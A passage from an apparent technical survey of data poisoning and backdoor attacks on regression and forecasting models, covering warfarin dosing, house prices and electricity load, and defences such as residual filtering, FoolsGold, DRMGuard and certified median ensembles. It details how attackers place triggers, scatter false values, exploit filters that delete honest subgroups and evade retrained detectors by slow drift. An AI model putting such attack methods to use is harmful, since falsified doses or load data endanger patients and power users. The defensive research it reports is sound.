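An attacker who wants to change one decision, as in the work of Naveiro and colleagues, has no reason to raise a model's average error, so targeted attacks are hard to notice. Suppose an attack triples the typical error for 1% of patients, from 0.1 to 0.3 of the dose range. Their MSE rises from 0.01 to 0.09, but the MSE over all patients rises by only 8%, from 0.01 to 0.0108. With 500 test records and normally distributed errors, chance alone shifts the measured MSE by about 6%, so a check on average accuracy would probably miss the attack.

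A backdoor is a targeted attack with a trigger, a pattern in the inputs that the attacker knows. The model predicts normally unless an input contains the trigger. In a forecasting model, the trigger can be a pattern in past readings.

### A trigger made of ordinary values

Simonov (2024) planted backdoors in ordinary least-squares models in *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, which is a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, not a peer-reviewed paper. Simonov used the warfarin and house price data, which had 4,683 patients and about 1,100 houses after cleaning.

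The trigger was a region of the data defined by a range for each of 50 to 60 inputs. Each range was ordinary, but at most about a tenth of the records fell within all of them. The attacker changed only the outputs of some training records in this region, raising them to the highest value in the data or part of the way there. Poisoning rates ran from 1.2% to 6.9%.

The attack worked much better on the warfarin data than on the house prices. With outputs scaled from 0 to 1, the most effective trigger raised the MSE in the region to about 0.3, while the MSE for other patients never exceeded 0.02. On house prices, the MSE in the region peaked between 0.11 and 0.14, only about three times the error on other houses.

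A good accuracy check would detect even the warfarin attack. If a tenth of the test patients lie in the region, they add 0.03 to the overall MSE, more than all the other patients combined. The attack goes undetected only if the defender's test data leave out the region or contain the same false doses.

### What it costs to move one prediction

The shared weights of a linear model limit targeting, and for ordinary least squares the limit has an exact form. To move the prediction for one record by Δ, an attacker has to raise the MSE on the clean training data by at least

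Δ² / (N·h)

where N is the number of clean records and h is the record's leverage among them. The leverages of all the records add up to the number of coefficients, so N·h equals that number for a record of average leverage. With one input and a constant, moving such a record's prediction by half the range of outputs raises the MSE by at least 0.125. With 205 inputs, as in Simonov's warfarin data, the minimum is only 0.0012. A linear model with many inputs therefore leaves much more room for a targeted attack, and unusual records are the easiest targets. Moving a whole region costs more than moving one record.

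An attacker can change a flexible model's predictions locally. Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, trained a neural network to price a financial option from five inputs. The attacker added 2,000 poisoned records to 200,000 correct ones. The poisoned records had prices 50% too high and all came from a region that covered less than a thousandth of the input space. The attacker also added 8,000 correctly priced records around the region to confine the errors to it.

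The network then priced 96.5% of test inputs in the region at 1.4 to 1.6 times their true value, while the MSE on ordinary test inputs rose by only 2.6%. Without the surrounding records, it rose by 30%. Li, Kesidis and colleagues call this confinement necessary, but in their second experiment the MSE on ordinary inputs fell by 5% without the surrounding records and rose by 21% with 8,000 of them. Some of these differences may therefore come from chance in training.

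### Studentised residuals

Simonov's defence deletes training records with large studentised residuals and refits the model. A studentised residual corrects for leverage:

t = e / (s·√(1 − h))

Here e is the record's residual, h is its leverage, and s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by N − d − 1, for N records and d inputs. The filter deletes a record if the absolute value of t is greater than 3.

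The correction reverses the masking of a single false record. In the six-point example, the false record at (20, 0) has a residual of only −0.66, but its t of −2.0 is the largest in size, followed by 1.4 for (5, 5). With six records and two coefficients, t can never exceed 2 in size, so the usual cutoff of 3 would flag nothing. Adding a second copy of the false record defeats the correction. Each copy then has a t of only −0.29, because if either were deleted, the other would still pull the line toward (20, 0).

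Simonov measured detection by the F1-score, which combines the share of deleted records that were false with the share of false records that the filter deleted. A perfect filter scores 1. These are the results when the attacker raised outputs to the maximum:

| Poisoning rate, house prices | F1-score | Poisoning rate, warfarin | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.93 | 1.41% | 0.96 |
| 2.68% | 0.97 | 2.86% | 0.98 |
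| 3.39% | 0.97 | 3.63% | 0.79 |
| 4.82% | 0.92 | 5.21% | 0.76 |
| 6.43% | 0.87 | 6.88% | 0.70 |

If the filter deleted no honest records, a score of 0.70 would mean that it missed almost half of the false ones. The scores were similar when the attacker raised the outputs only part of the way.

Simonov attributes the decline to the model adapting to the false records. At the highest poisoning rates, they made up more than half of the records in the region, like the local majorities that Zhao and Wan found in kernel regression. False records also inflate s. If a share ε of all records have the same residual r, they add at least εr² to s², so their t cannot exceed 1/√ε, ignoring leverage. This ceiling is 8.5 at a poisoning rate of 1.4% and 3.8 at 6.9%. Above about 11%, it is below 3, so all of these records pass, however wrong their outputs are.

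The thesis gives the training MSE before and after filtering but not the error in the attacked region, so, as with Proda, the figures do not show whether predictions recovered. Simonov also warns that a model will struggle to predict for a region if the filter deletes all its records.

### When trimming removes the honest subgroup

Such a deletion can help the attacker. Suppose a dataset has clean records for 1,000 patients. Twenty of them have a rare combination of gene variants and need a dose of 10 mg, while the other 980 need between 20 and 40 mg. The defender filters the data with a linear model that has no term for the combination and predicts about 30 mg for everyone. The filter deletes the 20 records with the largest residuals, and the defender then trains a flexible model that can learn the combination.

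The attacker adds five false records of patients with the combination, each with a dose of 40 mg, for a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The false records are about 10 mg from the filter's prediction, while the subgroup's genuine records are about 20 mg from it. The filter therefore deletes the 20 genuine records and keeps the false ones.

| Training data | Records of the subgroup left | Predicted dose for the subgroup |
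|---|---|---|
| Clean, no filter | 20 honest | 10 mg |
| Clean, with filter | None | No data; perhaps 30 mg |
| Poisoned, no filter | 20 honest, 5 false | 16 mg |
| Poisoned, with filter | 5 false | 40 mg |

Without the filter, the honest records outnumber the false ones four to one, which limits the error to 6 mg. The filter lets the attacker alone decide the dose, which is four times too high. In the earlier gene variant example, the attacker needed as many false carriers as there were honest ones.

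A defender who also filters the test data will not notice the harm, because the filter removes all of the subgroup's honest patients from the test set. Measuring each group's error on unfiltered test data would reveal the harm, and so would checking whether the deleted records have something in common.

### FoolsGold and the lone attacker

Simonov repeated the attack in federated learning, where participants train a model locally on their own data and send only the updates to a server that combines them. The server never receives the training records, so it cannot filter them. In the tests, one to six of ten participants were attackers, and the attackers held all the training records from the trigger region.

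On the warfarin data, one attacker raised the predicted doses in the region by at least 80%, and five attackers raised them by up to 450%. On the house-price data, one attacker had almost no effect and five doubled the predicted price. The attacks were weaker when honest participants also held records from the region.

FoolsGold, a defence from research on classifiers, assumes that attackers with a common goal send similar updates. For every pair of participants, the server calculates the cosine similarity

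(wᵢ·wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖·‖wⱼ‖)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are their updates. It gives each participant a weight that falls as the similarity to their closest match rises. With two to six attackers, FoolsGold reduced the MSE in the region to below 0.01, about the same as elsewhere.

FoolsGold made the attack stronger when there was only one attacker. Suppose that each of nine honest participants has a similarity of 0.95 to its closest match, and the attacker has a similarity of 0.3. Subtracting these from 1 gives weights of 0.05 and 0.7, so the attacker has 61% of the total weight, compared with 10% under a plain average. Two further steps in the algorithm widen the gap. The defence is therefore suited to stopping an attacker who controls many accounts, but it backfires when the attacker controls only one. It may also penalise honest participants whose data are alike.

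### Defences for neural networks

The defence by Li, Kesidis and colleagues searches for inputs where the network disagrees most with the slow but exact pricing program it is meant to replace. A large error is normal far from any training data but suspicious among training records, where the network should be accurate. In their test, deleting the records around the suspicious errors removed 1,823 of the 2,000 false records and only 24 from outside the attacked area. After retraining, about half of the error in the attacked area remained. The defence also needs a program that can supply the correct output for any input, which few defenders have.

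A defender may also receive a finished model without its training data. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that estimate a person's gaze direction or head position from an image. The attacker controls both the training data and the training process, and makes the model give the same output for every image that carries the trigger. Defences for classifiers usually test each class as the possible target, which is impossible for regression models because they have infinitely many possible outputs.

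The defence DRMGuard looks for the smallest change to a set of clean images that makes the model give nearly the same output for all of them. If a very small change is enough, it classifies the model as backdoored. It then retrains the model on the altered images with their correct outputs.

DRMGuard caught every backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model in ten in tests of four kinds of attack on one set of gaze data. On three other data sets, its accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, two detectors adapted from classification, did much worse, and overall Neural Cleanse was worse than guessing.

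DRMGuard's retraining cut the error on images with the trigger by 79%. Simply retraining on clean images cut it by 73%, so most of the benefit came from having clean data. Of two repair methods for classifiers, ANP cut the error by 17% and fine-pruning raised it by 6%.

Du and colleagues also tested a defence-aware attack that made the model's internal response to the trigger look more ordinary. DRMGuard's accuracy stayed at 95%, and the attack became less precise. They tested one such attack with one setting, and the defender had a clean sample equal to 10% of the data.

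### Attacks on a coefficient

Some analysts fit a regression to learn how strongly each input affects the output, and hardly use its predictions. They read a coefficient as the change in the output when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, calculate how far a single added record can change a chosen coefficient. If w is the list of clean coefficients and the new record has inputs x₀ and output y₀, the coefficients become

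w + A·x₀ · (y₀ − w·x₀) / (1 + x₀·A·x₀)

where A is the inverse of XᵀX and X is the table of clean inputs. The bracket is the new record's distance from the clean fit. The direction of the change, A·x₀, depends only on the record's inputs, so an attacker can choose inputs that change one coefficient and leave the others almost alone.

The attack was tested on 536 records of stock returns in Istanbul, predicted from seven international indices. Adding one record changed the chosen coefficient sharply but also moved others. A second version of the attack reduced the chosen coefficient to zero while keeping the others nearly constant, using a record five to ten times as large. If the data give returns as fractions, that record's eight values would average about 35% in absolute value, which a range check should reject for a single day. The records in the first test would average 4% to 7%, which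 is harder to reject.

An analyst could conclude from a coefficient near zero that an input is irrelevant, or from a reversed sign that a harmful factor is protective. When inputs are strongly correlated, a model can have badly wrong coefficients and still predict well. Suppose that two inputs each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and both true coefficients are 1. Changing the coefficients to 2 and 0 raises the MSE by only 0.02, but the second input now seems to have no effect. The usual confidence intervals don't protect against this, because they are calculated on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the data.

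Li, Lai and Cui did not test any defence. The tests described so far of Huber's loss, TRIM, iTrim, Proda, N-LID, BIG-LID, Sever and BayesClean all used indiscriminate attacks, so they do not show how well these methods protect a chosen prediction or coefficient. Certificates give a separate bound for each prediction, so they also cover targeted attacks.

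## Forecasting: falsified histories in electricity load models

Power companies forecast electricity demand, or load, with models trained on past load. If an attacker inflates the recorded loads, the forecasts come out too high and the company pays for capacity it does not need. If the attacker lowers them, the company may run short of power, which raises the risk of blackouts.

*Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) tested four kinds of model on falsified load histories. Hong (2017), in a blog post with the same title, calls it the first paper in load forecasting to formally address cybersecurity. Luo, Hong and Fang took hourly loads from a public forecasting competition, GEFCom2012, multiplied randomly chosen values by random factors, and then forecast a whole year. Support vector regression, which ignores errors below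 a set tolerance, held up best, closely followed by linear regression. A neural network did worse, and fuzzy regression, which gives each coefficient a range instead of a single value, did worst. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the falsification became large.

The same team then tried robust regression. *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) reports that two versions of reweighted least squares and a fit with the absolute loss were all more robust than the earlier models, and that the absolute loss did best.

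### How much falsification each model can take

Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) repeated these attacks with a new model of their own in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*. All the models used the same 289 inputs, which describe the trend, hour, weekday, month and temperature. The training data were the 17,520 hours of 2005 and 2006, and the test year was 2007. The attacks alter existing values instead of adding records, so the poisoning rate is the share of hours altered.

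The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the forecast error as a percentage of the true load. The attacker raised the chosen values by 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

| Poisoning rate | Linear regression | Reweighted, Tukey's loss | Absolute loss | Support vector regression | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
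| 40% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 22.7 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 21.9 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 32.5 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 37.2 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 28.7 | 19.3 |
| 90% | 42.0 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 |

If a model stops being useful at an error of 10%, about twice the error with clean data, then linear regression fails before 40%, Tukey's loss at 50%, the absolute loss and support vector regression at 60%, and the new model at 80%.

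These are far higher poisoning rates than robust regression withstood in the earlier tests. One reason is that the attacker falsified only the loads and left the hours and temperatures correct, so the false records gained no extra leverage.

The other reason is that the false values differ from one another. For hours with the same inputs, a model trained with absolute loss predicts the median recorded load, which stays close to the truth until the attacker has raised more than half of the values. With these random factors, about 16% of the false values are too low, so the attacker reaches that point at a poisoning rate of 59%. At 70%, the median is 22% too high, close to the measured error of 20.6%.

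An attack does much more damage when its increases vary less in size. Luo and colleagues conclude that their model keeps its error below 10% even when an attacker raises 70% of the values by 50% on average. That result holds when the increases have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. With the same average and a standard deviation of 25 points, the model's error was 28.3%, hardly better than linear regression's 32.4%.

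Tukey's loss shows the same weakness at a lower poisoning rate. When the attacker lowered 40% of the values by exactly 60%, its error was 23.9%, compared with 24.6% for linear regression. The reweighting starts from an ordinary fit that is about 24% too low, so the unaltered values lie 24% of the true load above the fit and the falsified ones 36% below it. This makes the typical residual so large that the falsified values keep about nine tenths of their weight. The absolute loss had an error of 8.2% in this test because most of the values were still unaltered.

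The new model first fits the data with the absolute loss, weights each hour based on its residual, and then fits a support vector regression that includes squared terms. The weight is highest for hours with a median-sized residual, rather than those that fit perfectly. This may explain why the model can recover from a bad first fit. If that fit is far too high, the honest hours all lie a similar distance below it, and that distance may be close to the median.

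Results on other data were similar. When an attack changed 70% of the values in the New England load data, by anything from an 80% reduction to a 20% increase, the error for the whole region was 4.9% for the new model, 9.4% for the absolute loss and 19.1% for linear regression. In individual zones of the competition data, however, the new model's errors under the same attack ranged from 7% to 18%, excluding one zone that no model could forecast even from clean data.

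### Few large errors and many small ones

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the errors of all the robust methods stayed at about 5.3% or below, even when the false values were three times the true load on average. Linear regression's error rose to 10% under the same conditions.

The robust models gave almost no protection when the attacker changed every value slightly, because a robust fit follows the majority of the data, which in this case was false. When the attacker raised the values by 10% on average, the error was 8.9% for linear regression, 8.9% for the absolute loss and 8.3% for the new model. The smallest change tested, an average increase of 2.5%, slightly reduced the error of linear regression, from 5.2% to 5.1%, presumably because the clean model had forecast 2007 a little too low.

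Later methods mainly address large errors. Huber's loss compares each residual with the typical one, and a large attack inflates both. *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues) therefore reduces the weight of a fixed percentage of hours with the largest residuals. This was much more accurate than the standard version when the false values were numerous or far from the truth, but the user has to choose the percentage. *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed percentage with adaptive trimming, an idea close to iTrim.

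Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, give each record a correction z of its own and minimise

½ Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)² + δ Σ |zᵢ/rᵢ|

where rᵢ is the residual and δ sets the cost of a correction. Dividing z by the residual means that correcting an enormous error costs hardly more than correcting a moderate one. The best correction is zero for residuals up to √δ and r − δ/r beyond. Substituting it back gives a loss under which a record beyond the cutoff has the weight (√δ/|r|)⁴. At twice the cutoff, a record keeps a sixteenth of its weight, compared with half under Huber's loss.

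Song and Wang report that the method substantially improved load forecasts under attack. Their model of the data assumes that the error in every falsified value is larger than any ordinary error, which is untrue when an attacker changes every value slightly.

### One false value in 25 training rows

The benchmark model does not use past loads as inputs, so a false value affects only one training row. Models that forecast the next few hours usually do use past loads, called lags. Jiao and colleagues point out that such time-series models suit short-term forecasting better and still need testing against these attacks.

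Suppose a model predicts each hour's load from the previous 24. Every recorded value then appears in 25 rows, once as the output and 24 times as an input. If a share q of the values is false and scattered at random, the share of rows with at least one false value is

1 − (1 − q)²⁵

The share of rows containing a false value is 72% at q = 5% and 40% at q = 2%. It passes half when q exceeds 2.7%, or 0.4% with a week of hourly lags. Scattered errors can therefore defeat methods that assess whole rows, as in the wide tables of Centofanti and colleagues, at rates that would be harmless in the benchmark.

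The position of the false values matters as much as their number. In a block of consecutive false values, most of the affected rows overlap, so a block of b values spoils only b + 24 rows. The following figures are for 438 false values, 5% of a year:

| Position of the false values | Rows affected |
|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 72% |
| 73 separate blocks of six hours | 25% |
| One block | 5% |

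An attacker who wants to spoil many rows will scatter the false values, but isolated false values are the easiest to spot in the series.

Even moderate errors distort the coefficients. Suppose a model has a single lag, and each value, measured from the average, is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. If an attacker moves 5% of the values up or down at random by three standard deviations of the series, the covariance between neighbouring values stays the same, but the variance of the input rises by 0.05 × 9, or 45%. The fitted coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.62, and the model reacts too weakly to recent changes. The false inputs also have leverage, which limits how much capping the residuals can help.

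### Repairing values instead of deleting rows

Because the damage comes from each false value appearing in many rows, the defender can clean the series before building the rows. If 5% of the values are false and the defender finds and replaces them all, every row remains usable.

Jiao and colleagues divide the detection methods for load data into two groups. The first uses only general properties of the series. One method in this group applies Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most one in nine values can be more than three standard deviations from the average, whatever the distribution. Another uses the second difference, which measures how abruptly the rate of change shifts. The second group fits a forecasting model and flags large residuals, using either a fixed threshold or one that is updated as new data arrive.

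A check on load readings has to account for daily and weekly cycles. If a town normally uses 700 MW at 2 a.m. and 1,300 MW at 6 p.m., a reading of 1,200 MW is ordinary in the evening but suspicious at night. A seasonal detector compares each reading with the median for the same hour on similar days and tests whether the difference is unusually large. Accounting for temperature can further narrow the range of expected readings.

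A robust filter combines detection with repair:

1. Predict the next value from the values already cleaned.
2. Compare the prediction with the recorded value.
3. If the difference is within a set limit, keep the recorded value. Otherwise, replace it with the prediction, or move it to the edge of the limit.
4. Continue from the cleaned value.

If the prediction is 1,000 MW and the filter allows a deviation of 60 MW, it replaces a false reading of 1,500 MW with either 1,000 or 1,060 MW, so the error does not carry over in full to the next prediction. The replacements are still estimates, so if there are many of them, the final model partly learns the assumptions built into the filter.

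*Electric Load Forecasting Based on Statistical Robust Methods* develops two procedures for finding and suppressing outliers in French load data, for forecasts up to a day ahead. The data also contain abrupt, lasting changes, which the paper calls breaks. A filter can easily misclassify these as false data. Suppose a filter predicts no change from the last cleaned value, and load rises by 500 MW when a large factory opens. If the filter moves readings more than 60 MW from its prediction to the edge of that limit, it needs nine readings to catch up, but if it replaces them with the prediction, it never catches up.

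### Slow drift and real heat waves

A filter has to adapt to real changes in load, and an attacker can exploit this by imitating one. Suppose genuine readings scatter around the seasonal pattern with a standard deviation of 5%, and the filter flags any reading more than 15% away from the pattern. An attacker inflates the recorded load by a further 0.1% of its original level each day.

If the defender keeps the pattern learned before the attack, the average reading reaches the limit after 150 days. If the defender instead retrains the detector daily on the last 28 days, the data it compares new readings against is on average 14.5 days old, so the gap between them never exceeds about 1.5%, less than a third of a standard deviation. After a year, the recorded load is 36.5% too high and the retrained detector still does not flag it.

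Keeping an old reference permanently does not solve the problem, because load also grows without tampering. At 2% a year, genuine growth would reach the 15% limit after seven and a half years, and false alarms would become common much earlier. A defender can run both the old and new detectors and investigate when their results start to diverge.

Jiao and colleagues tested ramps, in which the falsification grows steadily to the middle of a block and then shrinks. A check on second differences will find little, since a steady ramp changes slope only at its start, peak and end. Luo and colleagues list a slowly increasing bias on all data points and false weather and calendar data among the attacks that still need study.

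Attackers can also target the detector itself. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) studies smart-meter detectors trained on data that an attacker has poisoned. In *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, Hong (2019) warns that a coordinated attack can defeat existing outlier detection methods. *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* (Liang, He and Chen, 2019) uses a formula to calculate such an attack on linear regression.

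Stricter filters bring the opposite risk, deleting genuine data. A ten-day heat wave makes up 240 of the 17,520 hours in two years of data, or 1.4%. If the model predicts those hours badly and the defender deletes the 5% of hours with the largest residuals, the whole heat wave may be lost. The model would then have no data on extreme demand, when accurate forecasts matter most. Filtering removed the rare patients in the warfarin examples in the same way.

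Independent records can help to tell a heat wave from an attack, because real heat also raises the readings at weather stations and the load in neighbouring areas. In the competition data, the load of the 21st zone is the sum of the other 20, and Luo and colleagues falsified this total in their main tests. A defender who still had the 20 separate records could have found every false value by comparing their sum with the total. Such a comparison offers no protection against an attacker who can alter all the records.

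### False values at forecasting time

An attacker may not need to poison the training data. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) considers a forecaster who uses a fixed linear model that the attacker knows. Despite the title, the attacker changes only the recent values from which the forecast starts, to pull the forecasts towards a chosen series.

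The model forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast as an input for the next. Every forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the starting values, which makes it practical to compute the most effective change. In the model with one lag and a coefficient of 0.9, raising the last recorded load by 100 MW raises the next forecast by 90 MW, the one after by 81 MW and the forecast for 24 hours ahead by 8 MW. In tests on synthetic and real series, the optimised changes worked better than random or greedy ones.

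Training defences such as TRIM cannot prevent this, because the model is sound. A robust filter on incoming data can limit it, and also protects the next model if the company later trains on those values.

### Backdoors in neural forecasters

Neural networks allow a more selective attack. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in networks that forecast several related series together, such as traffic at many sensors. The attacker inserts a short trigger into some of the series at selected times in the training data and replaces the values that follow with a chosen pattern. The network learns to forecast that pattern after the trigger. Lin and colleagues report that they could steer the forecasts on five data sets while the networks stayed accurate on clean inputs.

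The attack differs from backdoors in ordinary regression in two ways. The target pattern becomes part of the recorded history, so both it and the trigger have to look plausible. And when the attacker uses the trigger on a live system, each false reading has to be ready before the true one is known. Lin and colleagues therefore limit how far the trigger and the pattern may depart from recent values.

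It is also unclear which training examples count as poisoned. Suppose a network uses 12 past values to forecast the next 12, and the attacker inserts a trigger of four values followed by a pattern of three. These seven false values appear in 30 overlapping training windows, but only three windows contain the whole trigger among the inputs and at least part of the pattern among the outputs. A defender who deletes all 30 loses many windows that do little to teach the backdoor, and the windows other than those three may not contain a complete trigger to detect.

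Lin and colleagues also looked for the times that are easiest to poison. They grouped the times in a traffic data set by how badly a clean network forecast them, then planted the same simple backdoor in one group at a time and retrained the network. The attack worked best where the clean network had the largest errors. Residuals are least useful to a defender at those times, because unpoisoned readings also lie far from the forecast.

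People find it hard to judge by eye whether a time series looks natural, so Lin and colleagues use anomaly detectors to measure how well the triggers are hidden. Limiting the trigger's size also helps the attacker against a robust filter, which changes only values outside its own limit.

This attack and a similar one called TDBA reach at most 12 steps ahead. *BadTime* (2025) extends the range to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data.

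## Certified regression: the median of many models

A defender who can't find the false records can still limit how far they move a prediction. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd do this as follows:

1. Assign every training record to one of T parts, where T is odd, by a fixed rule that uses only the record itself.
2. Train one model on each part, in a way that always gives the same model for the same data.
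3. Predict with all T models and return the median.

Under the rule in step 1, adding or deleting a record does not move other records to different parts. It therefore changes only one part, and at most one of the T predictions. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an addition, so it can change up to two predictions.

Suppose eleven models predict the price of a house in thousands of dollars, and nine of the predictions are 105 or lower. The median is the sixth-lowest prediction, so it stays within 105 as long as six predictions do. An attacker has to push four of the nine above 105, which takes at least four false records in four different parts. The prediction tolerates three false records, however extreme they are. In general, if m of the T predictions are within the limit, the number of tolerated changes is

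R = m − (T + 1)/2

A lower limit works the same way. For a range with two limits, the smaller of the two values of R applies.

In practice, the defender's data may already be poisoned. The guarantee still applies, because undoing an attacker's additions and deletions takes no more changes than making them. If the attacker made at most three, the models trained on clean data would also have had a median of 105 or lower.

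Unlike Sever's guarantee, this one does not depend on how the clean data are distributed.

### From votes to numbers

In earlier certified classifiers, many models vote on the class, and the certificate counts how many votes an attacker would have to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd turn each numerical prediction into a vote on whether the value is within the limit. The median is within the limit exactly when most of the votes are "yes", so a certificate for the votes is also a certificate for the median.

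The votes can also come from individual records. A nearest-neighbour model can predict the median output of the k training records closest to the input. Each added record pushes out at most one neighbour, so the same formula applies. If the model uses all records within a fixed distance, a new record does not displace an old one, and the prediction tolerates about twice as many changes. For example, if nine of eleven outputs are within the limit, it tolerates six changes.

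Hammoudeh and Lowd improve the guarantee for groups of models in two ways, the first of which is to let the parts of the data overlap. They divide the data into many small blocks, use each block in several models, and increase the number of models by the same factor. A false record now affects several models, but part of the attacker's effort is wasted because some of these models may already be above the limit or spoiled by another false record. Finding the attacker's best choice of blocks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases, so they use an optimisation program with a limit of 20 minutes for each calculation.

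The second improvement drops the assumption that a single change can move a model's prediction anywhere. The method retrains each model with each of its records left out in turn. If the prediction stays within the limit every time, an attacker needs at least two deletions to push it out. If this holds for all nine models in the example, pushing out four of them takes at least eight deletions, so the guarantee rises from three changes to seven.

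This tighter analysis covers deletions only. It also applies to an attacker who has only added records, because deleting those records restores the clean data. The analysis takes a lot of computing time. On one set of house prices divided into 51 parts, training on one processor core took about seven hours with it and under two minutes without it.

### The cost of small parts

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on five regression data sets and one set of spam emails. They counted a regression prediction as accurate if it was within 15% of the true price, three degrees of the true temperature or three years of the true life expectancy. The next table compares one model trained on all the data with the median of models trained on separate parts, before any attack.

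| Data set | Training records | Accurate, one model | Accurate, fewest parts | Accurate, most parts | Records per part with most parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Ames | 2,600 | 90% | 84% (25 parts) | 63% (251 parts) | 10 |
| House prices, Austin | 12,000 | 71% | 61% (51) | 45% (701) | 17 |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 74% | 75% (151) | 75% (1,001) | 48 |
| Temperatures | 308,000 | 86% | 86% (51) | 87% (3,001) | 103 |
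| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 93% | 80% (25) | 63% (201) | 13 |

The loss is large where each model is trained on ten to seventeen records, and there is none where each has about fifty or more. The second result may be too favourable because, for diamonds and temperatures, the model trained on all the data was a ridge regression, like the models in the group. A more flexible model might have made better use of the full data set.

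### The share of certified predictions

The certified share is the proportion of test predictions that stay accurate whatever the attacker does with a given number of changes. These are the results with the largest number of parts:

| Data set | Changes (share of training records) | Separate parts | Overlapping parts | Overlapping, tighter analysis (deletions only) | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
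| Ames | 20 (0.8%) | 52% | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| Ames | 60 (2.3%) | 15% | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Austin | 40 (0.3%) | 35% | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| Austin | 120 (1.0%) | 13% | 15% | 19% | 32% |
| Diamonds | 150 (0.3%) | 56% | 56% | 63% | 15% |
| Diamonds | 450 (0.9%) | 0% | 0% | 18% | 11% |
| Temperatures | 600 (0.2%) | 68% | 67% | 72% | 23% |
| Temperatures | 1,800 (0.6%) | 0% | 0% | 35% | 22% |
| Life expectancy | 30 (1.2%) | 47% | 49% | 53% | 29% |
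| Life expectancy | 90 (3.5%) | 0% | 1% | 18% | 18% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise their results as guarantees for up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training set is corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% is corrupt. The 50% figure comes from the tighter analysis on the Ames and life expectancy data, although models trained on overlapping parts of the data did almost as well without that analysis. The 30% figure comes from nearest neighbours on the Ames data.

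The nearest-neighbour results look better than they are. The neighbourhoods contained about half of the training set, so the model gave similar predictions for very different inputs. Such predictions are hard to poison but inaccurate. Even without an attack, only 24% of the temperature predictions were within three degrees of the truth. The temperatures have a standard deviation of 10.3 degrees, so if they follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would come that close about 23% of the time.

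Some of the zeros in the table follow from the formula. Even if all T predictions are within the limit, R cannot exceed (T − 1)/2, which is 1,500 for 3,001 parts. If each part has s records, the method therefore tolerates changes to less than 1/(2s) of the training set. Certifying a prediction against changes to 5% of the records requires parts with fewer than ten records each, and 20% requires parts with at most two. The basic method therefore can't reach the poisoning rates at which researchers tested TRIM, Sever and BayesClean, unless each model can learn from that few records.

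In most of the tests, the certified share rose roughly in proportion to the width of the margin before levelling off.

### Using the guarantee

The guarantees hold for all certified predictions at once, even against targeted attacks and backdoors, because each guarantee already covers the worst choice of false records for that prediction. If an attacker makes more changes than the stated number, a prediction may or may not hold.

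The defender has to choose the margin in advance. In the tests, it was centred on the true value, which a user doesn't know. A user who centres it on the prediction instead learns that a few false records cannot have moved the prediction far, but not whether the prediction is accurate.

The difference matters most for rare cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 had a rare combination of gene variants and needed 10 mg instead of about 30. If the defender divides the 1,000 records among 101 parts, at least 81 models are trained without any patient who has the combination, and this majority determines the median. Neither five false records nor the 20 honest ones can change the predicted dose much, so it is likely to stay near 30 mg for these patients, about three times too high.

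The guarantee also fails if the models share anything that depends on the whole data set. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not rescale the inputs of their model groups by the overall mean and variance, because one extreme record would then have affected every model. Settings tuned on all the records create the same dependence.

A guarantee that covers a limited number of false records offers little protection when one supplier contributes hundreds. The defender could put all of a supplier's records in the same part, so that the guarantee covers a limited number of dishonest suppliers instead. With one model for each of the 59 contributors to the warfarin data, the median could tolerate up to 29 dishonest contributors. This works only if a supplier cannot submit records under another's name and one supplier's data are enough to train a useful model.

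In *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) also divides the data by column, so that each model uses only some of the inputs. This protects classifiers against an attacker who controls a few inputs in any number of records, which dividing the data by record cannot do.

### Bounding every model that training could reach

A defender who wants to keep a single model can instead calculate which models poisoning could have produced. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this for models that learn in small steps, such as neural networks:

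1. Give each weight an interval that contains only its starting value.
2. For the next batch of training records, calculate the lowest and highest update of each weight that any permitted poisoning could cause, for any weights within the current intervals.
3. Adjust the intervals by these updates and continue with the next batch.

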